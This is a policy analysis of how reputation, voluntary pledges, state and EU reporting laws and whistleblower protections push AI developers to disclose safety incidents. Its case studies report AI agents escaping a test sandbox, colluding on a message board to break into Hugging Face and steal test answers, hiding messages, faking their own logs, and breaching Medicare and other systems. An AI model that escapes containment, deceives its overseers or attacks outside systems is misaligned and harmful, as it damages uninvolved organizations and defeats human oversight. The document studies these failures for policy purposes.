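Developers care about their reputation with customers, engineers and investors as well as government buyers, because all of these groups can take their money or work elsewhere. Governments have tried to use this by asking companies to pledge publicly to act safely and share what they know. These pledges carry no fines, so a company that breaks one mainly risks its reputation.

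Concern for its reputation will get a company to report only if people notice when it keeps quiet, can compare it with its rivals, and then act. In the worked example, reporting left the company 15 worse off than concealing, so it has to lose more than 15 in business, staff or goodwill by keeping quiet. Suppose it would lose 50 if all its customers left over its silence. If half of them notice the silence, half of those can compare the company with its rivals, and half of those switch, it loses only about 6 and keeps quiet. If each share is 70%, it loses about 17 and reports. One weak step can be enough to keep it quiet. If 90% notice and 90% of those can compare, but only 20% of those switch, it loses about 8.

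Each audience has trouble with at least one of these steps. Customers rarely learn that an unfavorable test result exists. Employees know much more, but they need a safe way to speak. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates nine AI companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Investors receive formal warnings, but these can be too broad to help an official find a fault in a particular model. For example, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its stock market listing warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Officials could do the most with the information but often lack it.

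### Scores for the White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight pledges to the Biden White House. One was to share information with governments and other companies about safety risks, dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Eight more companies made the same pledges that September, and Apple followed in 2024.

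*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether companies had kept their pledges, using 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text of the pledges. The evidence came from the companies' own public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest with their colleagues. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%.

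Four indicators concerned information sharing. All 16 companies belonged to a forum for sharing information, because all had joined a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute set up. Nine shared information with other companies, and seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks. Only two (12.5%), OpenAI and Anthropic, shared non-public information with the government, and both qualified through their 2024 testing agreements with the institute. Google and Microsoft have since signed such agreements, which would probably raise the share to 25%. The pledge may have contributed little to this, since the first agreements came more than a year after it and offered companies expert testing in return.

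Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company that quietly briefed officials would have scored zero. Reputation has the same limitation, because the public can't reward a company for a private report it never hears about. It can reward a company for announcing an agreement to share, so a developer gets much the same credit whether it then tells the government everything or very little.

The scores also do not measure whether the pledges changed anyone's behavior. All 16 companies published information about what their models can do, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. OpenAI, despite its high score, missed the indicator for reporting its model's limitations. Wang and colleagues blamed the pledges' vague wording and the lack of a system for monitoring them. They recommended that future pledges state what evidence would count as success, suit each company's role in the industry,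 and let the public check the results.

### The Seoul deadline and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The pledges developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would evaluate and manage severe risks from its models. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta met it, while xAI had only a draft.

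Mistral, a French company, and Z.ai, a Chinese one, also signed the pledge. Neither had published a framework by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence. By then Mistral had missed the deadline, a summit in Paris, by more than a year, with no obvious consequence. Most of the leading American developers did publish frameworks, so the pledge may have helped, but some already had them before the Seoul summit.

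A dispute about Google concerned a less precise part of the Seoul pledge. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card and published one about three weeks later. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the pledge. They wanted Google to say clearly which governments and outside testers had examined its models. Google replied that outside testers such as UK AISI had run safety checks on its models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

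That answer left open when the British testers had received the model, which matters a great deal for pre-deployment evaluation. The pledge could not settle the argument because it asked companies to explain how, if at all, governments took part in assessing risks, and it set no date for publishing test results. The lawmakers noticed that a document was missing because major releases normally come with one. They would have had much more trouble noticing if Google had published the document on time but left out a bad result.

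### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The accord contained four commitments but no dates. The White House announced deadlines after officials met the companies on 3 December. By then, the White House listed SpaceX in place of xAI.

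| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor who assesses the controls | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
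| An independent committee of the board that oversees all of this | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it morally binding. Its deadlines are also voluntary, and there is none for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The White House statement commits companies only to "aim" for a board meeting by the end of January (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

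Little of this involves telling the government anything. The external auditor, the internal team and the people who run the controls all report to a committee of the company's own board. If an auditor discovered that a developer's agent had broken into a hospital's computers, the auditor would tell the committee, which would make sure the company fixed the fault. None of the four commitments requires anyone to tell the hospital or the government.

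Officials may still learn more than before. An audit puts findings in writing, which makes it more likely that an employee or a court will later reveal them. The companies also now meet with a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. A developer might find it awkward to refuse these officials a copy of an audit, but it would then be responding more to their power over its business than to public opinion.

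### Grading the companies

Pledges are more useful to customers and journalists if someone rates the companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, does so about twice a year. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3, using 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. No company scored higher than a C+.

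The ratings make companies easy to compare, and they attract attention. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the July edition. The institute also sends each company a survey, which brings out some new information that companies would otherwise have little reason to publicize. OpenAI admitted that outside testers had finished their safety tests only after many of its own staff were using the model. Google DeepMind disclosed that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests without mentioning them in the summary model card.

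The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which did not answer, took the bottom four. This looks like the unraveling described earlier, but stopped partway: companies with less to show stay silent, and outsiders think worse of them. But part of the pattern is automatic, because answering counts toward the grade and gives the experts more to praise.

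Examples of anyone acting on a grade are much harder to find. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received an F, yet Musk signed the accord at the White House less than three months later. Anthropic had the best grade, but a federal appeals court upheld its designation as a supply-chain risk in the same month as the accord. Officials and judges had other reasons for these decisions, and the ratings evidently did not outweigh them.

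A bad review also did not stop companies from backing away from their safety promises. The institute's experts criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic still kept its grade and first place. When all the leading companies weaken their promises, a customer who wants the safest one has no better company to switch to.

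The second comparison tool is a long questionnaire about safety practices that companies can fill in under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of wealthy democracies started in 2023. The questions cover seven areas, including risk assessment, security, transparency and incident management. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run this reporting framework since February 2025 and publishes every submission in full.

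Among the nine companies in the index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed substantive reports. Meta, xAI and Mistral are also based in G7 countries but had filed nothing. Because every company answers the same questions, the reports are easier to compare than companies' own safety documents. But the questions are about practices, so a reader can learn how a developer says it handles incidents, though not necessarily what incidents it has had.

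### What companies promise to tell governments

The index treats incident reporting and government notification as one of ten indicators of information sharing, alongside others such as whether a company publishes its system prompts and whether it supports safety laws. It doesn't grade that indicator separately, so the table below gives the grade for information sharing as a whole, along with the notification promises that the Future of Life Institute found.

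| Company | Information-sharing grade | What it promises to tell governments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | Serious incidents, by the deadlines set in law |
| OpenAI | B- | "No policy" |
| Google DeepMind | B- | "Relevant information" about a model that poses an "unmitigated and material risk" |
| Meta | D+ | A summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, "as appropriate" |
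| xAI | D | No promise found |
| Mistral | D- | No promise found |

The three Chinese companies received a D or a D-. The institute listed their duties under Chinese law, mainly to report unlawful content and misuse, but listed no promises made by the companies themselves.

The survey asked whether a company has a formal policy of notifying outside authorities when a model exceeds its risk limit for release, even if the model stays unreleased. OpenAI chose the answer "there is no written requirement to notify any external body". It did so before the break-ins at Medicare and Hugging Face, as the index only used evidence from before 3 June. The company's record was better than its policy, since it had been lending models to two governments for well over a year.

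Google DeepMind has a written promise to share safety information with governments, but it leaves the company a lot of discretion. If a model reaches what Google calls a critical capability level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", then "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where this helps the safety of frontier AI. Google itself judges whether the risk is material, which information is relevant and which authority is appropriate, and there is no deadline. The promise does not apply if Google believes its safeguards have dealt with the danger, although a government might want to check whether they have.

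Anthropic once made a firmer promise in its safety policy, which said in 2025 that "We will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" whenever a model needed more protection than the company's second safety level provided, according to the Future of Life Institute's record at the time. The promise had a clear trigger and applied even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The institute's latest entry for the company instead cites a document describing how Anthropic reports serious incidents under California and EU law.

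These differences have little effect on the grades. OpenAI had no policy and Google DeepMind had a hedged one, but both received a B-. The experts had nine other indicators to consider, so a company could make up for a missing promise by doing well on those. A separate grade for notification would give developers a stronger reason to improve their promises. It could cover what triggers a report, who receives it and how soon.

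### The news that helps a company's image

Reputation has been fairly effective at getting companies to publish policies. Anyone can see whether a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy exists, and publishing one takes little effort. Reputation also encourages companies to publish favorable test results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that almost all leading developers publish scores on tests of what their models can do, while scores on tests of responsible behavior remain sparse.

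Companies also control much of what outsiders' tests reveal. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over what its system cards contain, including excerpts from outside testers' reports. Google DeepMind said the same of its model cards. Testers can sometimes publish separately. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has done so after OpenAI reviewed its report, and said the review had not changed its conclusions. But testers need OpenAI's approval to publish results from the period before a release, when unfavorable findings would be most useful.

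Developers disclose incidents more readily when somebody else is to blame. The index lists nine OpenAI reports since February 2024 on people who misused its models, such as hackers and propagandists working for foreign governments. Anthropic and Google have published similar reports. Governments can use this information, and publishing it makes the companies look vigilant, whereas reporting on its own runaway agent makes a company look careless. Several developers did publish such incidents in 2026, though in the Hugging Face case the victim had announced the breach first.

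Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that studies how companies share information, found that leading companies made significant progress between 2025 and 2026 in publishing data on how people use AI. But the prevalence of harms and serious incidents remains unknown, so a customer who wanted to avoid the developer with the most incidents could not identify it.

Public praise is an especially poor reward for sharing model internals. A developer cannot publish its weights without giving away its product, and if it shows them to officials in secret, it gets no public credit. Secrecy also limits the credit companies get for sharing information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had exchanged information on threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous abilities. It did not say which companies had taken part or what they had shared, so the public cannot tell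 which members contributed a lot and which contributed nothing. The secrecy may well be necessary, but it means companies need a reason other than reputation to keep sharing.

### Pledges as drafts of laws

Supporters can reasonably answer that pledges are valuable mainly as preparation for later laws. A pledge lets companies try out a practice before it becomes compulsory, and shows legislators what is feasible. Companies that already follow the practice have less reason to oppose a law requiring it, and may even want one that binds their rivals. The 2023 pledges were supposed to last only until regulations covered the same issues. The 2026 accord mentions that its measures might eventually become law, and Amodei called it only "a start".

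In Seoul in 2024, AI developers voluntarily promised to publish safety frameworks. California now requires the largest developers to do so, including any that care little about their ratings.

But a pledge can also take the place of a law. Basu reported that Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, presented the accord as proof that companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can make a company seem to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

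Whether a pledge leads to a useful law probably depends on how precise the pledge is. Legislators could copy the Seoul promise almost directly, because a framework either exists or does not. The 2023 promise to share information with governments was much less useful to them, because it did not specify what companies had to report or when. The 2026 accord is more specific, but a law that copied only its four commitments would make developers pay for audits that no government had a right to see.

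## Legal duties to report and the incidents of 2026

Governments can also order developers to report. Such a duty works partly as an incentive, because a company can break the law and will sometimes gain by doing so. The company still compares what it would lose by reporting with what it would lose by keeping quiet, and a duty can change both.

A legal duty to report can make concealment more expensive by adding a fine. In the worked example, reporting costs the company 35, while concealing costs 20 on average, given a one-in-five chance of exposure. If the example is in millions of dollars or euros, California's maximum fine of $1 million raises the expected cost of concealing only to 20.2, so the company still conceals. The EU could fine a developer with €20 billion in annual sales €600 million, which raises the expected cost to 140, so the company reports.

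A duty can also lower the cost of reporting because it applies to rivals too. Suppose 16 of the company's 40 in disclosure costs come from customers who would leave for a rival that has reported no problems. If rivals have similar problems and must report them, those customers have less reason to leave. Reporting then costs the company 19 instead of 35, and it reports even without a fine.

A legal duty to report also helps staff who want to tell the government about a failure. They can cite the law instead of having to persuade managers that reporting is good for business, and managers who refuse risk breaking the law.

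### Reporting rules in the United States and Europe

The first American reporting duty came from an October 2023 order by President Biden, which required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. The first reports were due in January 2024, and that September the department proposed a rule to make them quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

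The other rules that matter most now are California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the EU's AI Act with its code of practice.

| Rule | What developers must report | To whom and how fast | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act order | Training plans, ownership and protection of weights, safety test results | Commerce Department; quarterly under the proposed rule | Government could keep reports confidential | $10,000 or a year in prison for willful refusal | Revoked in January 2025 |
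| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents"; summaries of risks from internal use | State emergency office within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries every three months | Exempt from the state's public-records law | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same incidents and summaries | State financial regulator within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries every three months | Regulator may pass reports to other government bodies | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
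| EU AI Act and code | "Serious incidents" and possible remedies | European Commission's AI Office without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Officials must protect trade secrets and confidential information | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

The two state laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds. Two are deaths or injuries that result when someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or when a developer loses control of a model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but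 this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. A near miss is reportable only if it is of this fourth kind.

SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results by the day they release a new model. A system card satisfies this requirement, so companies that already publish detailed cards may have little to add. The state learns the results no earlier than the public does.

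The state could learn more from the confidential summaries of internal use, because they cover models that the public may never have seen. But California lets a developer choose another "reasonable schedule" for sending them, whereas in New York the regulator has to agree to the schedule, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Neither state requires developers to hand over model internals. The Defense Production Act order came closer, since it called for information on who owned a model's weights and how the company protected them.

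New York's law originally set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but amendments lowered them, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Even the original fines would have raised the expected cost of concealing to only 22 and 26 in the worked example. The amendments kept the shorter deadline, which may do more to speed up reports than the fines.

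Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, with the same definition of an incident. It is the first of these state laws to require outside audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*.

### What signing the European code is worth

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers that sign its safety chapter two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These developers also send the AI Office a report on each new model's risks and tests, which can contain results that the public never sees.

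Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission offered lighter treatment to companies that signed, in addition to any effect on fines. It would mainly check whether signatories followed the code. Other companies would have to show in some other way that they complied with the Act, and could expect more requests for information.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the full code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident deadlines. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

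The offer seems to have worked on most of the companies that governments want to hear from. But its effect is hard to separate from that of the legal duty to report, since a developer that refused to sign would still have to report serious incidents.

### Washington's opposition to state laws

The state duties may not last. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration would have to persuade a court or Congress to do so. In its 2026 comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws, KPMG wrote that it was not yet clear whether the administration would challenge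 them.

Congress could override these state laws directly, and the House draft of June 2026 would do so for three years. Other states have continued to propose their own rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus, despite federal opposition, on requiring companies to publish and follow safety frameworks.

California's SB 53 lets the state accept reports made under a federal rule instead, provided the rule is at least as strict. New York's law has a similar provision. Davis Polk notes that no such federal rule exists, so for now the provisions have no effect. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating a federal reporting duty, the United States would again have no such duty, as was the case after January 2025.

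### What California has received

California is the only state with enough experience to judge, and it has published very little. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) explains how to file an incident report or a summary of internal-use risks, but does not give the number received. The law requires the office to produce annual incident summaries beginning in January 2027. These will combine reports and leave out names, so they may reveal little about individual cases.

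At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. She added that when the law passed, none of the frontier companies met its thresholds for an incident report. A lack of reports could therefore mean that companies are complying fully, that many companies are concealing incidents, or that the law defines an incident so narrowly that almost nothing qualifies.

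Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group wants stricter federal rules, but its description fits the text of the law. The incidents of 2026 were the law's first serious test.

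### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. An investigation by METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

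Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing, KQED reported. Hugging Face published an account on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. Because OpenAI did not know sooner that its testing was responsible, a reporting deadline would have helped no more than a reduced penalty would have, but a duty to monitor agents better might have helped.

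It is harder to say when OpenAI should have known. OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, but limited the outside investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. A deadline that starts with discovery gives a company some reason to leave odd activity unexplained. New York's law handles this better because its deadline also starts once the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* discusses this difference, among others.

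Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Nobody had been killed or injured, so the attack could qualify only as deception of the developer. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI and that the test was probably not designed to elicit such behavior. But with no injuries and limited financial damage, they found it hard to argue that the attack demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

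Later evidence strengthened the case for a report. In July, Arnold and Llerena noted that public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, after Snow had testified, METR and Redwood reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much more like deception. The agents' cooperation might also bear on the risk of catastrophe, though the state could still reasonably conclude that a break-in at one company did not pose a great enough risk.

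The order of events supports Arnold and Llerena's main criticism, that the law makes a developer decide whether an incident shows deception and increased risk before it has to report anything. Often only an investigation can settle those questions, but a report is supposed to help the government decide whether to investigate.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, an earlier bill of his that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Wiener has an interest in defending his own bill and was running for Congress when he said this. But SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, which might at least have given the state a source of information other than the company.

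OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). One would expect this if a duty to report puts the same burden on all rivals. OpenAI had already suffered the bad publicity of a disclosure, so a stricter law would harm it relatively little and would make its competitors disclose their failures too. It may also have sincerely concluded that the law was too weak.

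### The disclosures that followed

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorized access to other organizations. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents either.

The attack on Hugging Face probably made the companies more likely to disclose other incidents. Journalists and legislators had started looking for similar cases, which raised the chance of exposure. One more incident also does less damage to a company that is already in the news for a worse one. Developers that searched their old logs for break-ins may have found some they had missed. These factors could all increase disclosure without any legal duty, but they may fade when public attention moves on.

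Voluntary disclosure also left gaps. Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents had hijacked a German website. The website's owner could have noticed the damage but, like Hugging Face, might have had difficulty telling whose agents were responsible. To prevent the next attack, a government needs to know which model was responsible and what instructions it had, so victims' reports can only partly replace reports from developers.

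Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. OpenAI had already made its belated admission about Hugging Face, and that news may have prompted Anthropic's disclosure. The victims might eventually have announced the intrusions themselves, but tracing them to Claude would have been much harder without Anthropic's logs. Anthropic's disclosure therefore seems more valuable than OpenAI's, although Anthropic had less to lose once a rival had admitted something similar.

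### Why a deadline might not have helped Australia

The Medicare breach is the best argument for a reporting deadline, because OpenAI had documented it by 12 August 2026 but didn't email the victim, Services Australia, until 10 September. If the clock had started on 12 August, the deadline would have been 15 August under New York's 72-hour rule, 17 August under the European code's five-day limit, and 27 August under California's 15-day limit.

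None of these deadlines clearly applied. New York's law had not taken effect, and the breach involved no death, injury or catastrophic damage that would make it reportable in California. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information, so laws on personal data breaches probably did not require a report either. The European code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but it was unclear whether it applied, because the victim was Australian and the agent was internal.

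Even if SB 53 had applied, it would have required OpenAI to tell California, not Australia. The law lets the state pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments or victims. The US government might have warned the Australian government, but SB 53 doesn't require it to. Developers' agents can attack computers in any country, so a duty to report only to the developer's own government will often leave out the people who most need the warning.

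OpenAI rightly told the victim first, but the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only when the prime minister's office did. Officials then worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, according to the messages in Information Age. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may also have been affected.

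A legal duty to report could have shortened both OpenAI's delay and the Australian government's. A law that names a recipient gives that recipient a reason to check its inbox, and OpenAI would not have had to choose an address meant for tips from the public. Without OpenAI's email, Services Australia would probably not have discovered the breach.

### The European Commission's questions

European officials had a stronger legal position than their counterparts in California. In October 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their agents' attacks, including whether any had hit organizations based in the EU. By early December it was assessing the replies and preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Bloomberg.

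By mid-October, almost three months had passed since OpenAI publicly admitted the Hugging Face attack. If the Commission still had to ask who the victims were, the companies' earlier disclosures had left out something basic. The Commission did not have to rely on goodwill to get an answer, because the AI Act lets it fine a developer that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading reply.

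It is uncertain whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and one of the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape from a test. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) also reported that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. Stanciuc's account suggests that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

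Both sides have a reasonable case. The exemption lets companies experiment without asking permission, and a broad reading of the Act could bring ordinary laboratory work under regulation. But the harm here happened outside the laboratory, to organizations that had not agreed to take part. If the exemption covers such incidents, developers will have no duty to report failures of their newest models, which governments know least about.

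The code promises signatories lighter treatment, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed, and both received requests for information. News reports of the inquiries do not mention Meta, which had refused to sign and had also disclosed an incident. The Commission may simply have thought the other two cases more serious, but the inquiries give undecided developers little encouragement to sign.

American officials have had to use more general powers. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and called its leaders' decisions "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Mission Local reported that members of Congress had demanded key records from the company "to little avail". In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the attack (LAist, *California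 is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The lawsuit could reveal internal documents that SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to disclose, but it may also make other developers more reluctant to admit their failures.

### Protecting employees who speak up

Whistleblowers can make up for some of the weakness of these laws. In the worked example, suppose six employees know about the problem and each has a 4% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 22%, which raises the total chance of exposure from 20% to about 37%. Concealing the problem then costs the company about 37 on average, slightly more than the 35 it costs to report. Protecting whistleblowers can therefore make it less expensive for the company to report a problem than to conceal it, which a $1 million fine cannot do.

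SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for disclosing information, or to use contracts to prevent them from disclosing it. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's transparency rules or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" because of a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who reports through it.

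The whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility. A member of the safety team probably qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the company's servers and notices an agent attacking a hospital might not. The protection also does not cover telling the hospital or a journalist.

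Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law to the authorities. But the narrow definition of an incident limits this protection. If a developer has no duty to report a break-in, keeping quiet about it is not a violation, and an employee who wants to expose the silence has to find some other law that the company has broken. A broader reporting duty would protect more whistleblowers even if the state never collected a fine.

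New York's law has no whistleblower protections, a serious omission given its low fines. The EU's protections are stronger, at least as written, because the AI Act extends Europe's general whistleblower rules to people who report violations of the Act.

It is too early to know how much these protections achieve. The Hugging Face attack came to light through its victim and the Medicare breach through OpenAI, with no public sign that a protected employee played a part in either disclosure. But more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed a letter in 2026 calling for slower AI development. Signing a letter is much less risky than giving the attorney general confidential logs, but it suggests that some employees may be willing to speak up about their concerns.

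### The quality of compelled reports

Skeptics argue that legal duties to report lead to reports written by lawyers to reveal as little as possible. SB 53 makes such reports easy to write. An incident report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more afterward may file an amended report but does not have to. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a cautious lawyer might prefer a vague sentence to a detailed one that could turn out to be wrong.

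Such a report on the Hugging Face attack could have left out almost everything that made the incident informative. Arnold and Llerena list questions it need not answer: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether similar incidents had happened before. OpenAI's voluntary account and the outside investigation went well beyond what the law would have required, despite the limits on the investigators.

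That evidence covers what the law requires, but nobody outside the government can yet read what companies file. Voluntary reports can be just as guarded. OpenAI had no clear duty to email Services Australia, and when it did, it called the breach only a "security vulnerability". It also offered a briefing and supporting evidence, which would have been the useful part of the email if officials had read it sooner.

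Even a report with little detail can be valuable if the government can ask questions about it. California's emergency office must review incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no specific power to demand more detail. The European Commission has that power, and New York's regulator will be able to write rules that could require fuller reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53, says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

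Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a full report would interfere with containing the damage, the company send a simple notice first and a thorough report once it has dealt with the problem. They would lower the threshold for these notices and keep narrow definitions for more demanding reports. They also recommend minimum standards for risk assessments, because a company that must report only what its assessments find could otherwise do fewer of them or do them badly.

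If developers filed more reports, governments would need more people to read them. An emergency office that receives a description of deceptive behavior in an unreleased model may not know whether the behavior is alarming or routine. Arnold and Llerena therefore want states to share reports with federal agencies and outside experts, and find it "confusing" that some state laws restrict sharing internal-use assessments. Developers would want firm limits on who sees such material, since each additional agency with a copy makes a leak more likely.

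## The threat of restricting a model's release

A government that can keep a model off the market may get information from developers even if no law requires them to report it. Developers share what officials ask for because they hope officials won't restrict their products. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said the American review program relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

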